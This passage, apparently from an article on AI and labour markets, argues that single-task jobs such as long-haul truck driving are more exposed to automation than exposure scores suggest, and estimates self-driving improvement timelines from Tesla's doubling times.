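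Truck driving, the job of about 3 million Americans, is the clearest case where these scores could mislead. The survey found nobody using generative AI to drive trucks, but a self-driving truck wouldn't appear in it as a tool that drivers use. Imas argues that because a long-haul driver's job is mostly one task, truckers are at greater risk than management consultants, whose exposure scores are much higher. Freund and Mann estimate that only 2% of occupations have a single task that takes more than half of working time.

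Uneven progress does little to protect a job with one dominant task, because the job's future depends almost entirely on the rate of AI progress in one domain. For driving, that rate is very uncertain. Making critical mistakes a hundred times rarer would take about 14 years at Tesla's doubling time before May 2025, but only about three years at its more recent doubling time.
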